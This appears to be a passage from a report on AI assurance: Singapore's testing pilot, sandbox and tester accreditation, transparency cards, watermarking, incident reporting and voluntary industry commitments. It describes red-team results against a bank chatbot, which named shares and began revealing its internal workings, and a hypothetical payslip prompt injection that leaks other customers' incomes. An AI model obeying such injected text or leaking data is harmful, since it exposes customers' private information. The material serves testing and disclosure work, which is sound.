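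Participants also asked for more training, common standards, accreditation of testers and better automation. They hoped that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result, but the pilot couldn't establish whether they would. At Changi Airport, for example, PRISM Eval attacked the chatbot while Guardrails AI simulated a range of passengers, so their results weren't comparable.

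The pilot used volunteers and had no control group, and the organisers didn't ask to see the test results. Companies that volunteer for outside testing may already be more careful than others. The pilot is therefore good evidence of the practical difficulties, but it can't show that outside testing made the applications safer. That would require comparing failures after launch in similar applications with and without an outside test.

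### Results from the sandbox

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The AI Verify Foundation introduces deployers to testers, and each deployer picks a tester after commercial discussions, as the foundation's own *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* explains. The pair has three months to finish the tests and write a case study. Despite its name, the programme doesn't provide a software environment for testing.

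AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a set of slides for applicants, sets out the terms. The deployer and tester keep the results confidential unless they agree to share them, and the published case study covers the method and the lessons. Regulators may observe unless a participant declines, and the application receives no certification at the end.

By May 2026, the AI Verify Foundation had counted 30 tested applications from 14 sectors (*Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, 2026), which matches the pilot's 17 plus 13 new cases. Three deployers from the pilot, Changi General Hospital, NCS and Fourtitude, returned with a different tester, so they presumably found the first round worthwhile.

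One of the new cases involved Jingjai, an assistant that answers staff questions about insurance and benefits at the technology arm of the Thai bank KBank. It is supposed to give facts but no advice. In AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai*, the testing firm Vulcan says it combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. This produced 1,276 test cases, or 319 for each form of language.

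Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Attacks in romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because Jingjai didn't fully understand them. A bank that looked only at the success rate would have mistaken this for good security. Jingjai also named particular shares when asked which stocks to buy, began to describe its own internal workings, and showed bias against people from rural areas. These findings are useful to any bank with a multilingual chatbot, but the case study gives no success rates, so readers can't judge how large the differences were.

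AI Verify Foundation's *Chatbot for Children and Youths* describes how the tester, AIDX, assessed MangaChat's chatbot, which offers early emotional support, mainly to users aged 7 to 17. The chatbot moves through four stages, from opening conversation to crisis advice, and AIDX tested them separately because each carried different risks. AIDX could see only inputs and outputs. It used 1,070 benchmark prompts as well as attacks and factual questions.

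AIDX's automated judge reliably caught openly unsafe replies but was less precise when a verdict required clinical judgement, so people reviewed all of its results. AIDX spent about 20 days on the job, including ten studying the product and the relevant regulations and only three running the tests. A tester's quote that covers little more than running prompts probably leaves out much of the necessary work.

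### The AI Tester Accreditation Programme

A bank looking for a tester has had little guidance, because nobody had clearly defined what makes an AI testing firm qualified. The foundation gave this as a reason for its new accreditation scheme, according to Singapore's economic development agency (EDB, 2026). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, announced the scheme on 18 May 2026.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* is open to firms that test generative AI applications as a service, but not to those that only sell testing software. The foundation checks a firm's technical competence by comparing the tests the firm says it can do with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. It also looks at the firm's track record and commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its capacity to take on work, and whether its declared business matches its abilities.

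Firms pay no application or accreditation fee. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which they have to apply for renewal and meet any new requirements. On 14 October 2026, IMDA's chief executive named the first five firms, which Chee lists as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five are also listed among the pilot's testers, and together they had worked on 18 of the 30 applications in the pilot and sandbox.

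The foundation accredits the firm, so the bank can't call its chatbot accredited. The foundation also states that accreditation doesn't guarantee that a system is safe, and it lists several things that fall outside an assessment:

- **Later changes.** The assessment describes the system at the time of the test, so it doesn't cover a new version of the model.
- **Integration with other companies' systems.** A test of the chatbot by itself doesn't cover what happens when the bank connects it to a credit agency's database.
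- **Risks outside the agreed scope.** A firm that tested for leaks hasn't vouched for fairness. New risks that emerge later also fall outside the scope, as do differences in how the bank deploys the system.

The bank is still responsible for deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It should also ask what the firm's accreditation covers. The foundation's example of a guideline is the Starter Kit for LLM applications, so a buyer shouldn't assume that an accredited firm has proved it can test agents.

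The published criteria don't include independence, although accreditation was meant to ensure it under the 2024 framework. A firm could meet every criterion and still have a stake in the product it tests. At an event in May, Fion Lee-Madan of the testing firm Asenion said accreditation would let firms prove their independence as well as their competence. The published criteria don't support the claim about independence, so the bank has to check for itself whether a tester is independent.

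### ISO/IEC 42119-8

Accreditation would mean more if testers had a common method to follow. Singapore has proposed one, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming of text-to-text systems. IMDA says the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, and should make results easier to reproduce and compare.

BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* for comment. It treats benchmarking and red teaming as complementary and would explain how to interpret and record the results. It covers prompt-based attacks but not others, such as poisoning the training data.

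It also deliberately leaves out figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This suits a document meant to cover everything from shopping assistants to medical chatbots, but it makes results harder to compare. One tester could use 50 prompts and another 1,000, and both could follow the standard, although a clean result from the first would be much weaker evidence.

The standard is still at an early stage. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the stage code in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. The project started on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8* from DIN, the German standards body. In mid-2026, ISO listed it at stage 20.00, meaning that ISO had registered the project and a working group had a draft. The planned document is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects where methods are still developing.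 A tester who claims to follow ISO/IEC 42119-8 today can therefore only be following a draft.

### The UK's approach

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, compares three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. The government decided that it was too early to accredit firms and chose to begin by certifying professionals.

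The government's main reason was that the market was too young. The government counted 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, but their services varied widely and few technical standards existed to judge them by. Certifying a process could imply agreement on best practice where there was none, and could make it harder for firms to improve their methods. Certification could also be slow and expensive. A comparable certificate in cybersecurity took six months to a year on average.

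In the roadmap, the government instead promised a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that assurance work requires, and establish what information testers need from their clients. Certification or registration of professionals could follow, perhaps starting with auditors. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

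Singapore announced its accreditation scheme eight months after the roadmap came out. The two governments' decisions conflict less than they appear to, because competence is easier to define for a narrower job. Singapore's scheme covers only technical testing of generative AI, while the British government was considering everything from bias audits to reviews of a company's management.

Singapore and the UK also use "accreditation" differently. In the UK roadmap, it means that UKAS, the national accreditation service, confirms that an organisation works competently, impartially and consistently. Singapore's published criteria don't include impartiality. British buyers also face a difficulty, because the government said that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

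### Questions to ask before hiring a tester

The bank can ask any firm, accredited or not, the questions below. They are based on problems that arose in the pilot and sandbox, and on the British government's list of information that testers need.

| Subject | Questions | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which version, languages and risks will you test? Which of our main risks will you leave out? Does your accreditation cover this work? | A careful test of the wrong risks can look like a clean result |
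| Access | Will you see our instructions, retrieved documents and logs, or only the replies? Can our systems handle the number of prompts? | Advai could improve its attacks on CheckMate because it knew how the steps fitted together |
| Independence | Did you build any part of this product? Do you sell the filters you might recommend? Does your fee depend on the result? | A tester may profit from a good result, or from a bad one that leads to another sale |
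| Test data | Who wrote the prompts, and has our product team seen them? How many are variations on the same question? Who checked the correct answers? | The bank's own examples are realistic, but may share its blind spots |
| Judge accuracy | How often does your judge miss failures and raise false alarms on answers like ours? Does it use the same model as our chatbot? Who reviews its verdicts? | A judge that worked well elsewhere may not recognise bad advice about loans |
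| Retest triggers | Which changes to the model, instructions, data or connections would make your report out of date? What would a retest cost? | A contract that names the triggers avoids an argument later |

The question about filters applies to some firms in the pilot and sandbox. Vulcan, for example, sells custom filters and monitoring as well as tests, and its case study recommends stronger controls and tighter monitoring. The recommendation may well be right, since Jingjai named shares to buy. But because Vulcan both found the problem and sells products to fix it, the bank should get a second opinion before buying them.

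The bank should also agree with the tester in advance on what it will receive, because some testers in the pilot were reluctant to reveal their methods, particularly for red teaming. At a minimum, the bank needs the number of test cases and the definition of each metric. It also needs every failure with the prompt that caused it, because it can't check whether a fix has worked without the prompt.

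### Who pays the tester, and who approves it

A tester who depends on the bank for next year's contract has a reason to please it, and can do so without falsifying anything by agreeing to a narrow scope. *Closing the assurance divide* (2026), from the US-based non-profit Partnership on AI, distinguishes external assurers with a contract from independent organisations such as universities and civil society groups. The firms in Singapore's programmes belong to the first group. According to the sandbox slides, some may work for free in the hope of later business. IMDA and the foundation were working on partial funding for testing fees in 2025, but the money would go to the deployer, which would still choose the tester.

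Companies also pay for their own financial audits, and those audits are still considered useful. A flattering report is a waste of money if the bank wants to find faults before its customers do, but it is more tempting if the bank plans to show the report to customers or a regulator. The bank can reduce this problem by having its risk committee hire the tester, agreeing on the fee and scope beforehand, and giving readers the whole report, including the failures. Universities and civil society groups wouldn't depend on the bank's fees, but they would need funding from elsewhere and access that the bank might refuse.

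Accreditation raises a different conflict. IMDA writes the Starter Kit, and its subsidiary, the foundation, uses the kit to assess testers and may then introduce them to customers. The foundation also invites accredited firms to help shape new standards. Because so few organisations are involved, a mistake can pass from one to another unnoticed.

The kit contains IMDA's mistaken figure of 10,000 prompts for detecting a 0.01% failure rate. The figure had already appeared in the pilot report, in a guest article by a co-founder of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, and IMDA probably took it from there.

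In the scheme's defence, the foundation had to assess firms against some guide, and few others existed. It earns no fees from approving firms, and annual renewal lets it regularly remove those that have fallen behind. If ISO adopts the testing standard, experts from other countries will have a say in the method. In the UK, UKAS relies on international technical standards, which keeps the two roles further apart, but the shortage of such standards is one reason the government decided to wait. Singapore chose to start sooner with a less independent arrangement. It could make the arrangement easier to trust by including outsiders in accreditation decisions and publishing its reasons for refusing or withdrawing accreditation.

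## Disclosing, labelling and reporting incidents

The bank now has its own test results and a report from an outside tester, but customers will see neither unless the bank publishes them. It also has to decide how to label the advertising images it makes with AI, and whom to tell if the chatbot harms someone.

### A "food label" for models

In Singapore's 2024 framework, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation proposed that companies disclose the same basic facts about every model on a label, much like the ingredients list on food packaging. The bank rents its model, so it would mostly read these labels rather than write them. The table lists the label's seven items, and the last column suggests what the bank could do with each.

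| Item | What the label covers | Use to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Types of training data, and how the developer processed them | Check whether the data covers its customers' languages |
| Training infrastructure | The equipment and, where possible, its environmental impact | Fill in the energy entry in its risk register |
| Evaluation results | The tests and their main results | Decide which tests to repeat on the chatbot |
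| Mitigations and safety measures | Steps such as correcting bias and preventing leaks of sensitive data | See which protections it still has to add |
| Risks and limitations | Known risks, and what the developer is doing about them | Add missing harms to its own list |
| Intended use | What the developer made the model for | Check that answering loan questions is within scope |
| User data protection | How the developer will use and protect users' data | Compare the label with the contract |

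The bank needs to see the label before it chooses a model, and again when the developer changes the model. IMDA and the foundation accepted that companies would withhold some details to protect trade secrets, and they left the industry to agree on a baseline for disclosure, perhaps with help from governments. They also wanted governments to receive more information about models that could affect national security or society.

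Most of this is no use to a customer who wants to know whether she can trust the fee the chatbot has just quoted.

### The Chatbot Info Card

IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* are for that customer. They came out on 20 July 2026, according to *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The guidelines recommend a "chatbot info card", a single page of essential facts in plain language. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital minister, compared the card to a medicine label.

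The deployer writes the card because users expect answers from the deployer when something goes wrong. The guidelines cover chatbots for customers and the public but not internal tools, so the hospital in the earlier example wouldn't need a card for its triage chatbot.

The guidelines are voluntary, but IMDA strongly encourages a minimum. The card should cover four areas, with at least one "substantive" disclosure in each, meaning a specific statement that users can act on. The bank should show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first opens the chatbot, and keep the card easy to reach from inside the chatbot after that.

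The bank's card might look like this. All the entries are invented except "We take safety seriously", which is IMDA's own example of a statement that doesn't count.

| Area | Useful entry | Empty entry |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot can be used for | Answers questions about our home and car loans. It can't approve a loan, change your repayments or give tax advice. | Your smart banking companion. |
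| How reliable and safe it is | It sometimes quotes an old fee. In our November test, it got 4 of 300 questions about fees and loan terms wrong. Check your loan agreement before you pay. | We take safety seriously. |
| How the bank uses and protects data | We keep conversations for 12 months. The company that supplies the model may not train on them. You can delete yours under "Settings". | We handle your data in line with our privacy policy. |
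| How to report a problem | Press "Report" under any reply, or ask for a member of staff. We answer within two working days. | We value your feedback. |

The useful entry on reliability shows the customer what is likely to be wrong, how often, and where to check. The bank didn't have to include the test result, because IMDA lets deployers describe in words how well their safeguards work. Without a number, though, the customer can't tell whether "we tested it thoroughly" means 300 questions or 30.

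The minimum is also easy to meet selectively. Suppose the bank's tests found that the chatbot gave men and women different advice in 3% of paired questions. The bank could warn about outdated fees, leave out the bias, and still meet the minimum of one substantive disclosure in that area. Anyone checking the card should therefore compare it with the test report.

IMDA recommends publishing the card by the time outsiders can use the chatbot, even in a trial. The bank should update the card within a reasonable time after a change that matters to users, such as a very different model, looser filters or a new feature. A redesigned screen or a minor model upgrade may not need an update. If the bank let its chatbot change repayment dates, the first entry in the table would become false. A "last updated" date on the card would help users notice that it was out of date.

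### What to leave out

IMDA accepts withholding information when it would take more effort to produce than it is worth to users, or when disclosing it would reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Deployers also don't have to vouch for supplier claims they can't verify.

With data leakage, for example, the bank can disclose a test result without giving away the method. It could publish the statement "The chatbot can open only your own account. In November, testers tried 200 times to get another customer's data and failed every time." It would withhold the wording of the attacks and its filter settings. If one of the attacks still worked, the bank shouldn't publish it, but it could disconnect the chatbot from customer accounts until it had a fix.

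Companies can use each of these reasons to withhold more than they should. Disclosing a safeguard's failure rate gives an attacker very little help, so security is a weak reason to withhold it. Even when a safeguard is a trade secret, IMDA expects the deployer to disclose what protection exists and how effective it has been. The allowance for suppliers is easier to abuse, because a bank that never asks its developer anything will have very little to disclose. A reviewer can check for this by asking to see the bank's questions to the developer and the replies.

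Some results are too sensitive to publish but still need outside scrutiny. The bank can show them in confidence to a regulator or an independent tester, and state on the card who has seen them.

### Do people read the card?

IMDA writes that consumers rarely read terms of service, privacy policies and technical documents, but gives no figures. It chose the card's four areas after interviewing chatbot users in Singapore, whose most common concerns included what happens to their data. The interviews are reasonable evidence of what people want to know, but not of whether they will open a card, understand it, or use the chatbot differently afterwards.

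Real cards should provide better evidence. Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe planned to introduce them within 12 months of the launch, according to The Straits Times' *New transparency guidelines for genAI chatbots*. The Singapore newspaper Tabla reports that DBS already tells users of its two chatbots that they are dealing with generative AI and offers them a human operator.

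The bank could count how many new users open its card. After a trial, it could also ask 30 customers where they would check a fee and whether the model's supplier can train on their conversations. If hardly anyone opens the card, the bank should put its most important warning in the safety statement or next to the fee itself.

In September 2026, a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether the government would make such disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses like healthcare or services for children. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that the guidelines were a voluntary baseline. It said that for specific risks it would consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm could result, and how well existing measures work, but it did not commit to a requirement.

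### How an invisible watermark works

While an info card describes a system, content provenance concerns a single picture, recording or text, which may spread far beyond the company that made it.

An invisible watermark is a pattern of changes to an image's pixels, each too small to see. One program adds the pattern, and a matching program looks for it later. Some methods build the watermark into the image generator, so that every picture it produces has one.

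One common way to watermark text is to change the model's choice of words. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then makes the green ones slightly more likely. The detector uses the same key to count the green words.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the detector finds 140, that is more than five standard deviations above the expected number, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A 20-word reply with 14 green words has the same 70% share, but ordinary text of that length would have at least that many about 6% of the time. The method therefore doesn't work well on short chatbot replies.

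*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, compares several methods:

| Method | Content | How it adds the mark | Reported robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Text | Favours green words | Fragile if someone paraphrases the text |
| SynthID | Text | Shifts the probabilities of words | Moderate; needs a long text |
| Stable Signature | Images | Retrains the last stage of the generator | Over 90% after someone crops away 90% of the image |
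| SynthID-Image | Images | Uses one neural network to add the mark and another to read it | Over 99% after common edits |
| StegaStamp | Images | Also uses a pair of networks | Survives printing and photographing |

The image results are impressive, but they cover common edits rather than determined attempts to remove the mark. The survey concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker who knows how the system works internally.

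Detecting a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's tool produced or altered the content, but it doesn't show who used the tool or whether the content is misleading. If someone runs a genuine photograph through an AI editor that adds a watermark, the photograph may be mistaken for a fake.

### How signed records work

The other main approach is to attach a record of the content's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes an open standard for this. Version 2.4 dates from April 2026, according to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026).

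The record is called a manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. When the bank's image tool creates a picture, it calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly be different if anyone changes the picture. The tool puts the hash in the manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.

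A viewer's software can then recalculate the hash and check the signature. If someone has repainted part of the picture without updating the manifest, the two hashes won't match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, which gives the viewer a history of the changes.

A valid manifest proves that the owner of the certificate made the statements in it about this exact file, but those statements could be false or incomplete. For example, someone could photograph an AI-generated image on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures. The manifest would correctly identify the camera, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the scene was real. The AI Verify Foundation warned in 2024 that people could use provenance tools to create a false sense of authenticity.

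The more common problem is that the manifest disappears. Taking a screenshot or uploading the file to most platforms removes it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

### Why a missing label proves little

A picture without a label may be a genuine photograph, may come from a generator that doesn't add labels, or may have lost its label after it was made. A detector may also not recognise another company's watermark. In 2024, there was no common standard, so only the company that had added a watermark could read it.

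Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures on a website are AI-made, and 180 of them still have a label that viewers can check. Of the other 820 pictures, 120 are AI-made, so a missing label lowers the chance that a picture came from AI from 30% to about 15%. A missing label is much weaker evidence when the picture comes from someone who wants to deceive, since that person would have removed the label.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people could treat a missing C2PA record as suspicious only if all content normally had one, including real photographs. For that to happen, camera makers, editing software companies, websites and news organisations would have to cooperate.

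Adoption is still limited. *AI Watermarking* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025. Companies that labelled their output mostly labelled images. Signed records have spread further. In October 2023, Leica released the first consumer camera to support them. Adobe includes them in its Creative Cloud software, and some image generators attach them.

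The bank could keep the signed original of every advertising image and put a visible caption on the published copy. The caption should distinguish between a picture of a family that doesn't exist and a real photograph from which AI removed a lamp post. The AI Verify Foundation recommended standard categories for such edits, because a single "made with AI" label covers both. It also noted, without giving figures, that consumers understood provenance tools poorly.

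### Reporting a weakness before it causes harm

Software companies often invite outsiders to look for security flaws, sometimes for a reward. The finder reports a flaw privately. The company typically has 90 days to fix it, then publishes the details and credits the finder. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation propose the same process for safety weaknesses in AI.

Suppose a researcher discovers that a sentence hidden in an uploaded payslip makes a bank's chatbot reveal other customers' incomes. She reports this to the address on the bank's website. The bank turns off uploads that afternoon, asks the model's developer for help, and agrees with her on a date for publishing. It shouldn't leave uploads on during the 90 days before publication, because someone else may find the same trick.

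Such a weakness can be harder to fix than a faulty line of code in ordinary software, because a filter that blocks one hidden sentence may miss a reworded version. The bank should test many variations before it announces a fix. It should also publish enough detail for other companies to check their own chatbots, but not a working prompt that attackers could use.

### Reporting an incident and choosing a threshold

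Once someone has been harmed, the bank has to decide who needs to know. If it tells a regulator about every wrong answer, the serious cases will be hard to find, but if it reports only disasters, nobody outside the bank will notice a pattern of smaller failures.

The bank can also miss a large problem if it applies its threshold to each complaint separately. If the chatbot quotes 400 customers the wrong fee and each loses $20, no single loss seems serious, but the losses total $8,000 and have one cause. The bank could log every error, alert a manager when the same one affects ten people, and tell affected customers whenever it has cost them money. These figures are only examples, and the bank should choose its own before the first incident.

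Singapore's framework, NIST's generative AI profile and the EU's AI Act differ a good deal on incidents. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the EU rule.

| | Singapore, 2024 | NIST, 2024 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding on providers of high-risk AI |
| What counts | "Severe AI incidents", which it leaves others to define | AI contributes to a listed harm, even to one person | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
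| Who reports | The organisation involved | Organisations work out the roles | The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name |
| Who receives the report | People inside the company; possibly the public, an information-sharing centre and the government | No set recipient | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened |
| Deadline | None | None | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |

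NIST's definition is the broadest and includes psychological harm, so it is a good basis for the bank's internal log, where an extra entry takes little effort. The EU definition is narrower because each report requires the company to investigate and an authority to respond within seven days.

### Which EU duties now apply

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. The dates below come mainly from the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

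| Duty applies from | Duty |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office |
| 2 August 2026 | Companies tell people when they are dealing with AI and label deepfakes; providers of new generative systems mark their output |
| 2 December 2026 | Providers of generative systems already on the market before August also mark their output |
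| 2 December 2027 | The main duties begin for high-risk uses that the act lists, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The main duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes transparency as the main new subject for August 2026. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's guide, says the extra time for marking output doesn't apply to the duties on chatbots and deepfakes. If the bank offers its chatbot in the EU, those transparency duties already apply.

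The new timetable keeps the original start date of 2 August 2026 for Article 73, the incident-reporting rule. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 yet. A system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly, so the bank's old credit model might never fall under Article 73. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

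### A borderline case

Suppose a European bank builds a tool that reads loan applications and rates each applicant, and introduces it in January 2028. In March, an analyst finds that the tool has been giving lower ratings to people from two districts where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. Loan officers relied on the ratings and refused 38 people whom they would otherwise have accepted.

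The tool is high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness; a chatbot that only explains loans would not be. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats misclassification as a possible incident and counts indirect causes. The tool's ratings are an indirect cause even though a loan officer made each final decision, because the refusals wouldn't have happened without them.

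The harm is harder to classify. Banks already report major computer failures under a separate EU law, so under the draft they would report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73. The Commission wants these reported only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale". It doesn't give a number, and 38 people is not obviously a large scale. But one of its examples is a model that uses postcodes and so systematically rejects people from mostly minority neighbourhoods, which is very close to this case.

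The bank should report it. The discrimination was systematic and would have continued if the analyst hadn't noticed, and the similarity to the Commission's example outweighs the low number. The bank has at most 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, and can send an incomplete report first. If the same tool was doing this in three EU countries at once, the case might be a "widespread infringement", which must be reported within two days.

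Before repairing the tool, the bank should save a copy of it and the logs, because until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the bank had bought the tool from another company, it would be a deployer and would have to alert the supplier and the authority immediately, which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours.

If the tool had misread one applicant's payslip and the bank had mistakenly refused him, the answer would probably be different. The Commission's draft uses a wrongly refused loan to illustrate indirect causation, but a single mistake would fail its test of scale. Under NIST's definition, harm to one person can be enough. The bank should log the error, correct the decision, and check whether the tool has misread anyone else's payslip.

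## Whether voluntary frameworks change what companies do

The bank could have launched its chatbot without a list of harms, an outside tester or an info card, because the frameworks that recommend them are voluntary. This doesn't prove that the bank did the work because of the frameworks, since a cautious bank might have tested its chatbot anyway. A careless bank could also praise the frameworks without testing its chatbot.

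### Four claims to keep apart

A company that says it "supports" a framework may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Claim | At the bank | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The company endorses the framework | The chief executive signs a pledge to test chatbots before launch | The signed pledge |
| It has adopted the procedures | The bank has a testing policy, a budget and someone in charge | Dated documents, and staff who know about them |
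| It does what the framework recommends | Testers tried 300 prompts on the current version, and the bank delayed the launch because of one answer | Test records, and decisions that changed because of the results |
| Fewer people come to harm | Fewer customers pay a wrong fee | Rates of harm before and after, at this bank and at similar banks that didn't follow the framework |

Adopters need to be compared with other banks because chatbots may improve everywhere. Suppose wrong fees fall from 30 to 18 per 10,000 conversations at banks that adopted a framework, and from 28 to 20 at banks that didn't. The adopters improved by 12 and the others by 8, so the framework might account for the difference of 4. But banks that volunteer may also have better staff, which could explain the difference instead.

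### Codes for model developers

Most evidence on conduct concerns developers of large models, because they have made public promises to governments. Four codes matter most.

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to do eight things:

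- test their models with internal and external red teams
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who find weaknesses
- mark AI-made audio and images
- report publicly on what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change

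The promises applied only to models more powerful than existing ones and were supposed to last until regulations covered the same subjects. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

The G7, a group of large democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and adopted its main documents that December. These include principles for everyone who works with AI, consistent with earlier international principles, and a code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced systems. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains how the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, turned the code into a reporting scheme in February 2025. Companies answer 39 questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the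 answers.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the closest link to law. Developers can choose whether to sign it, but they have to meet the duties in the AI Act either way. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists these duties. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. (The 180 or more signatories that Xinhua mentions signed a separate code, on transparency.)

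The newest code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A developer controls its models during training and use, an internal team checks the controls, and an outside auditor assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board then receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

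The accord had no dates at first, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The last column of the table below suggests what an outsider could ask to see.

| Deadline | Commitment | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who leads it, and whether it can delay a release |
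| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, scope and other business with the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, and what happens to a model that fails them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | A summary of what the committee decided |

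This is more specific than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check on 1 January whether Meta has named an auditor. But a company could meet every deadline before its auditor had examined any models. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing the audits, and there is none for publishing the results. The White House's wording on the board meeting is also weak. The companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

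### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The most detailed study of conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has an internal red team. They then searched each of the 16 companies' public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for every indicator for which they found enough evidence.

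The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with four points (13%). The averages for each commitment varied even more than one would expect from the companies' totals.

| Commitment | Average | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Marking audio and images | 92% | Half of the companies didn't make such models and got full marks anyway; the rest averaged 84% |
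| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 got a point for belonging to a US government consortium; only two shared non-public information with the government |
| Red teaming | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the risks listed |
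| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders' reports | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | The study gives both figures |

The two figures for model weights differ because the study is inconsistent about Palantir's score. The average is 17% if Palantir scores zero, as in the study's text, and 23% if it scores 100%, as in the results table. Either way, most companies published nothing that earned a point.

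A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues argue that, because at least one company earned each security point, the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The scores can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for steps in the right direction, even when a company's other actions undermined those steps, because the White House hadn't defined what "protecting children" required.

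That vagueness made scoring difficult. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of 480 (76%), well above the roughly 50% expected if each had awarded points at random about half the time. The team settled the other items by discussion. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for scoring disagreements to explain.

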